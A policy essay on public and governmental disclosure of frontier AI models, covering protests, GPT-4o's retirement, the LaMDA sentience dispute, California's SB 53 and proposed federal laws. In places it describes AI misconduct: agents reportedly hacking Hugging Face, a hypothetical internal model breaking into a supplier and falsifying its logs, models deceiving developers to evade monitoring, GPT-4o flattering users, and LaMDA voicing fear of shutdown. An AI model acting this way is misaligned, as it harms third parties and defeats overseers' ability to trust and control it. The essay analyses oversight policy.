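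Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic four days later. He wants the company to stop recursive self-improvement, spend its money lobbying for an AI treaty between two countries, and warn its users about its product. He was on his tenth day when Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, described a gap between how urgent the danger is, according to AI safety advocates, and how willing they are to take drastic action.

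All these campaigns were small, so their failure to stop anything is weak evidence about what a mass movement could do. The US government stopped Claude Fable 5 in June without pressure from a protest movement, and security professionals organised a petition to bring the model back.

### Violence against people at AI companies

The most serious attack came in April 2026, the same week Mythos Preview was announced, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard (Barr, 2026, *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*). Gunfire hit the house a few days later.

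According to The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*, Moreno-Gama was carrying a document that discussed the danger AI poses to humanity and listed the names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. His lawyer and parents said he was having a severe mental health crisis and called the event a property crime at most. PauseAI said he had posted on its public chat server but had never been a member.

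The attack may not have been a response to the model announced that week, since the model was Anthropic's and the target was the head of OpenAI. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) describes the suspect as an opponent of AI in general. Wired reported that earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI.

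Hiding a model would have done little to prevent either incident, since Altman is famous and OpenAI's offices are easy to find. Less prominent employees have more to lose from publicity. A company can describe a model's abilities and risks without naming the people who built it, and the list of addresses is a good reason to leave their names out.

### How users brought GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. When paying customers protested, it restored the model for them within days. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of them had needed more time to move tasks, such as developing creative ideas, to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

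Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week GPT-4o was removed. According to Free Press Journal, about a third of these posts described the model as more than a tool, and 22 per cent treated it as a companion. Between August and October, Lai gathered over 40,000 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o. People who post under such a hashtag are likely to be unusually attached to the model, so her figures don't show how most users felt.

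On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The #keep4o movement called this a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Users signed a petition and, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), planned demonstrations at OpenAI's headquarters and in other cities. OpenAI retired the model on the announced date.

The first protest therefore kept the model available for about six more months. It worked when OpenAI had removed the model without warning and many customers were angry at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that by 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users were choosing GPT-4o on a given day. That share was small enough for OpenAI to accept losing them, though it is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and it understates the demand because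 only paying users could choose the model.

OpenAI still offered versions of GPT-4o to software developers through its API, a paid connection that lets programs send requests to a model. VentureBeat reported that one version, chatgpt-4o-latest, would leave the API on 16 February while others stayed. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate their lost companion. They had to imitate it because OpenAI had never published GPT-4o's weights. Anyone who had downloaded DeepSeek-R1 could have kept using it after a similar announcement from DeepSeek.

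GPT-4o gained its defenders through months of daily use. A model that a company keeps secret, or announces but doesn't release, can't gain defenders this way. Millions of people had heard of Mythos Preview by May, but few had used it and hardly anyone would have missed it.

Popularity is also a poor reason for keeping a model. The Decoder describes GPT-4o as known for a complacent, people-pleasing style, which was part of what people missed. If companies kept the models with the most devoted users, they would tend to keep the ones that flattered people best, whether or not those models were safe.

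### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

GPT-4o's users mostly wanted to keep something they valued. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, argued in 2022 that the company's conversational language model, LaMDA, deserved protection for its own sake. Google had announced LaMDA the year before but had not opened it to the public.

Lemoine began talking to LaMDA in the autumn of 2021 to test whether it would produce hate speech. He told the Washington Post that if he hadn't known what it was, he would have taken it for a seven- or eight-year-old child who knew physics. BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022) reports that his concerns grew when LaMDA began producing statements about its rights and personhood. He submitted an argument to Google that LaMDA was sentient, meaning capable of feelings. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that his evidence included transcripts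 of nine conversations. In one, LaMDA's answers describe it as a person who fears being turned off.

Google said it had investigated the claim and found it baseless. The company put Lemoine on paid leave on 6 June for breaking confidentiality, and fired him in July. Google's complaints included his attempt to hire a lawyer for LaMDA. Lemoine disputes this in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), saying that LaMDA asked for a lawyer and that he only made the introduction.

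Almost all other researchers rejected Lemoine's conclusion, as Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*. The transcripts are weak evidence because LaMDA learned to write from text by people, who often say that they have feelings and fear death. Lemoine also asked leading questions. In the conversation he published, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. Soon afterwards, the writer Janelle Shane got GPT-3, a similar model, to give an equally fluent interview about being a squirrel.

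This objection weakens the evidence for sentience but doesn't prove that the model isn't sentient. If a model's claim to have feelings mostly reflects its training, so does its denial, especially if the company has trained it to deny them. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers thought it somewhat unlikely that the models of the time were conscious but took seriously the possibility that their successors would be.

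Lemoine lost his job over the publicity, which changed little for LaMDA. Google kept developing it, and in March 2023 opened its Bard chatbot to the public, running on a smaller version of LaMDA. About two months later, Google moved Bard to a newer model, which drew nothing like the protests over GPT-4o.

### What disclosure could do for a system with disputed interests

Lemoine's disclosure gave outsiders a dramatic claim without the means to test it. They could read his transcripts, but only Google could ask LaMDA different questions, examine how it produced its answers or inspect its training data. Independent researchers with access to the model could have done all of this under a confidentiality agreement.

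Researchers who study AI welfare, the possible interests of AI systems themselves, mostly recommend procedures of this kind. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue for a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests that matter morally. They don't claim that any existing system meets either description. They want companies to acknowledge the question, assess their models for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. They warn that people could mistreat a system that has interests, or sacrifice human interests for one that has none.

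*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), by Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas, recommends sharing findings with the public, other researchers and the authorities, except where the information could help irresponsible people create conscious systems and mistreat them. The same risk counts against publishing a system's weights, since anyone could then run copies of it and treat them however they liked.

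Public sympathy may also go to the wrong systems. Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo argue in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025) that companies should design AI systems so that people's emotional reactions fit what the systems really are. Thousands of people mourned GPT-4o because of the way it spoke. A system that had feelings but wrote dryly would probably attract no mourners, so a rule that applies to every model would protect it better than public sympathy would.

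In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included possible risks to the models' welfare and the loss to users who value a particular model. The promise covers models that nobody outside the company has heard of, which a public campaign could not protect. But outsiders can't ask what happened to a model unless they know it existed. An announcement that it exists, without further details, would be enough to let them ask.

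## What the law requires developers to disclose

California was the first US state to pass a safety law for the most advanced AI models, which lawmakers call frontier models. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers of these models to publish some information and to give the state other information in confidence. A company can comply without telling the public that a model exists.

### Which companies the California law covers

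The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later training by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a "large" frontier developer and has many more duties.

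Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere, which is a simple version of the marginal risk test.

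### What a company must publish

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The developer must follow its framework and review it every year. If the developer makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

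A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially changed model. A smaller frontier developer's report can be little more than a product description, with the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outsiders were involved in the assessments. Many developers already publish a system card, a document about a new model's tests and risks, and they can use it to meet the requirement if it contains this information.

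Restricted access counts as release under this law, so a developer must publish a report if it gives a model to a few dozen partners for their own use, but not if it gives the model to an organisation such as METR mainly for evaluation.

Companies may remove material from these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the removed material for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this ban excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith and doesn't prohibit silence.

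### What goes only to the state

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. Only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries.

All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

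- Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

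Under SB 53's first definition, a company doesn't have to report the theft of a model's weights until someone gets hurt, and by then a warning may be too late to help.

The public can't obtain any of these reports through a public records request. The Legislature reasoned that the information could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. OES and the state's attorney general may pass incident reports to lawmakers, the governor and the federal government. From 1 January 2027, OES must produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents.

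### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a large developer trains a model called Heron and uses it only to write code and run experiments. The table shows what SB 53 would require the company to disclose about it.

| Event | To the public | To the state |
|---|---|---|
| Training ends | Nothing | Nothing |
| Staff start using Heron | Nothing beyond the general framework | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally within three months |
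| An outside organisation tests it | Nothing | Nothing more |
| Heron breaks into a supplier's computers and does $10 million of damage | Nothing | Nothing |
| Staff find that Heron has falsified its activity logs, making a catastrophe materially more likely | Nothing directly, though OES may include it in its annual totals | An incident report within 15 days |
| The company decides never to release Heron | Nothing | Nothing |

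The public might therefore never hear of Heron. The state would know more, but perhaps not much more, because the company has to summarise its risk assessments but doesn't necessarily have to include the model's name, its test scores or the work it does. Under Kokotajlo's voluntary commitments, the company would have published those scores on a public website.

The supplier might not hear from the company either. SB 53 does not require developers to warn victims, though other laws on data breaches might apply. Requiring developers to report such break-ins to the state would not close this gap. In the Medicare case, a confidential report to a California office would not have helped Services Australia, which needed a warning from OpenAI.

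### Protection for employees, and fines

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. If an employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

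SB 53's whistleblower protection applies only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer who notices something alarming while fixing Heron's servers probably doesn't qualify. Older California law protects her if she reports a violation, but a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law. SB 53 also doesn't protect conversations with journalists, so it would not have covered the people who spoke to Axios in November.

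Only the attorney general can seek fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. That is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that could be fined. The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that ignores its reporting duties faces no penalty under this part of the law.

### The law's first year

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that SB 53 had not covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The attack fell outside the law's incident definitions. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause comes closest to covering the attack, but it applies only when a model deceives its own developer.

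OpenAI asked for a stronger law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information, a description that would fit what OpenAI's own agents had done.

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review on 18 September. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), he asked experts to consider changes that included making loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack reportable and having independent organisations verify companies' filings. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which would also let the state order an immediate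 shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The Legislature has not enacted these proposals.

Critics had complained about verification before the law took effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation said in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is less critical. It describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check it.

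The statute's wording supports the critics. OES can receive and review reports, but SB 53 gives it no right to inspect a model or see the tests behind a summary. California has started to fill this gap. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws that Newsom signed in September. One creates a framework for independent audits, and the other creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence.

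A year after SB 53 passed, Ziosi and colleagues still consider some basic questions undecided, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also say the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their judgement is fairly well informed, though some of them have since taken jobs that give them an interest in the outcome, one at OES and another at Anthropic.

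Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* told company lawyers in early 2026 that OES had no official reporting system yet, only contact details on its website. It also warned that the law doesn't define "discover", even though the 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident. A company working through millions of log entries could argue for weeks about when that was. The first annual totals aren't due until January 2027, so in December 2026 the public couldn't tell how many incidents companies had reported, if any.

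### Europe, New York and Illinois

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of when a general-purpose model meets the test for "systemic risk", or of when the company knows that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission could hear about a model before it is finished. The Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk. But the Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, so an American company might not have to notify the Commission of a model like Heron.

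The Act also requires reports of serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable in Europe but that future incidents may not be.

New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, was the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

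### Proposals for a federal law

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October. None of the proposals below is known to have become law by early December. Bills still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will expire.

| Proposal | Made public in 2026 | Main disclosure requirement | Last known status |
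|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 25 June | Report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Publish frameworks and audits, and report incidents within 72 hours | In House committees |
| Senate transparency bill | 24 September | Disclosures enforced by the Federal Trade Commission | Announced by four senators |
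| Anthropic's draft | 16 October | Publish safety plans and model reports, and report major incidents | Private draft |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal | 26 October | Disclose how a company uses AI to develop new models | Policy proposal |

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The bill borrows much of SB 53, including the quarterly summaries about internal use, but would close several of that law's gaps. Companies would have to report any unauthorised access to weights or loss of control, even if nobody died or was injured. This would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. The 72-hour reporting period would start when the company had enough facts to reasonably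 believe that an incident had occurred, which is harder to postpone than a "discovery".

Officials would also see more than the public. A company could black out parts of a published report but would have to send the Commerce Department the full version. It could delay publishing a report on a model released under confidentiality for security reasons if the department got the report first. Fines could reach $1 million per day for each violation. A company that reported an incident 60 days late could owe up to $60 million, compared with $1 million in California.

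The smaller House bill, proposed by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would give the Commerce Department 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). This would make it harder for a president to keep a damaging report secret.

*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would apply to certain AI companies. In an earlier letter, published by the Office of Senator Britt, the four senators behind the bill compared system cards to nutrition labels and said companies must keep disclosing new developments after release. The comparison suits products on sale, but Heron is not a product, so it would have no label.

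DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that an October proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would give the federal government a closer look at how companies use AI to build new models. Outsiders can't infer this from a company's products, and the information could reveal that development was about to speed up. It would also help rivals, so the public should get only a summary.

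### Who could halt a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the procedure described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could issue an order lasting up to 45 days based on a preliminary finding. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order, so it would learn of a suspension even if the model was secret.

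Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could suspend a model, and it would need a judge's approval first. According to CNA, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage. Only harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer would count.

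Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement, because the Commerce Department sent a letter in June forcing it to withdraw Claude Fable 5. An independent judge is still a sensible safeguard against a politically motivated order. But going to court takes time, and if agents are already breaking into other companies' computers, even a day spent preparing a case could be harmful. The FRONTIER Act would handle such an emergency better, and its time limits would reduce the harm from a mistaken order. However, the act restricts only orders based on imminent catastrophic risk, so it might not prevent another export control like the one on Fable 5.

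Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both would override some state laws on the same subjects, so a weak federal law could leave the public with less information than California already requires. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the draft in November as early, private and one of several competing proposals.

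### The White House's unpublished framework

The government already had a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release but had not published it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that officials had finished the framework by 1 August and previewed it to selected technology companies. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy favoured the largest companies because officials had left most smaller and open-source developers out of the preview.

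Officials have a good reason to keep individual test questions secret, because a developer could train its model to answer them. That doesn't justify hiding the general rules, such as which models need a review. If those rules are secret, a small company can't prepare to follow them, and the public can't judge whether a government review means a model is safe or whether officials treated two companies alike.

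### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Confidential reports create a new target for thieves. OES holds summaries about the internal models of several companies, and someone who stole them could learn which company was most worth attacking. The summaries don't have to contain weights or working attacks, so the added risk from SB 53 is probably small. It would be larger under the FRONTIER Act, which would give the Commerce Department unredacted reports. The bill would let a company require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it. Officials could follow the same rules and take away only their conclusions, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

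The state might also misuse what it learns. Bostrom warned that openness about capabilities could show a government when to take over a project, and under the FRONTIER Act the department that received the reports could also halt the model. A company that feared this would have a reason to write bland reports. Honest reporting is less risky in California because the state's office can't currently halt anything, but that would change if it gained the shutdown power that Newsom's experts recommended. The best answer to this objection is to constrain the state's power with hearings, time limits and courts. Denying the government any power to act on a warning would also reduce the threat to companies, but it would make the government less useful in an emergency.

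Public reports may contain too little. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law may even encourage vagueness, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework and can reduce that risk by promising less.

Even a vague framework has some value, because outsiders can compare it with other companies' frameworks and notice when a company drops a promise. Employees can also cite it when reporting a violation. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and making large developers publish a redacted audit every year. The largest would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess their safety, including their internal use of models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted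 by Capitol Releases, thought this would provide "actual insight" into internal deployments.

The thresholds can miss dangerous systems. Researchers commonly estimate training computation by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. DeepSeek reported that the model underlying R1 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of Europe's. SB 53 also covers only general-purpose models, so it excludes specialised tools like those that redesigned toxins.

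Supporters reply that a threshold spares small companies and focuses on the models most likely to have new abilities. The Legislature acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and California's technology department must review the definitions every year. The FRONTIER Act is less flexible. It would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods will probably let developers build dangerous models with less computation.

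The revenue threshold is a greater weakness for secret models. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion from investors, trains one very powerful model and sells nothing. Under SB 53 it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it wouldn't have to publish a framework or send the state summaries about internal use. Because it had released nothing, it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report either. It would also be exempt from the FRONTIER Act's quarterly reports, since the Act's large category requires both high spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. Anthropic's published framework, as Baker Botts describes it, would cover developers of very large models that have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual research spending above $1 billion. The start-up would therefore be covered if it spent more than $1 billion on research in a year.
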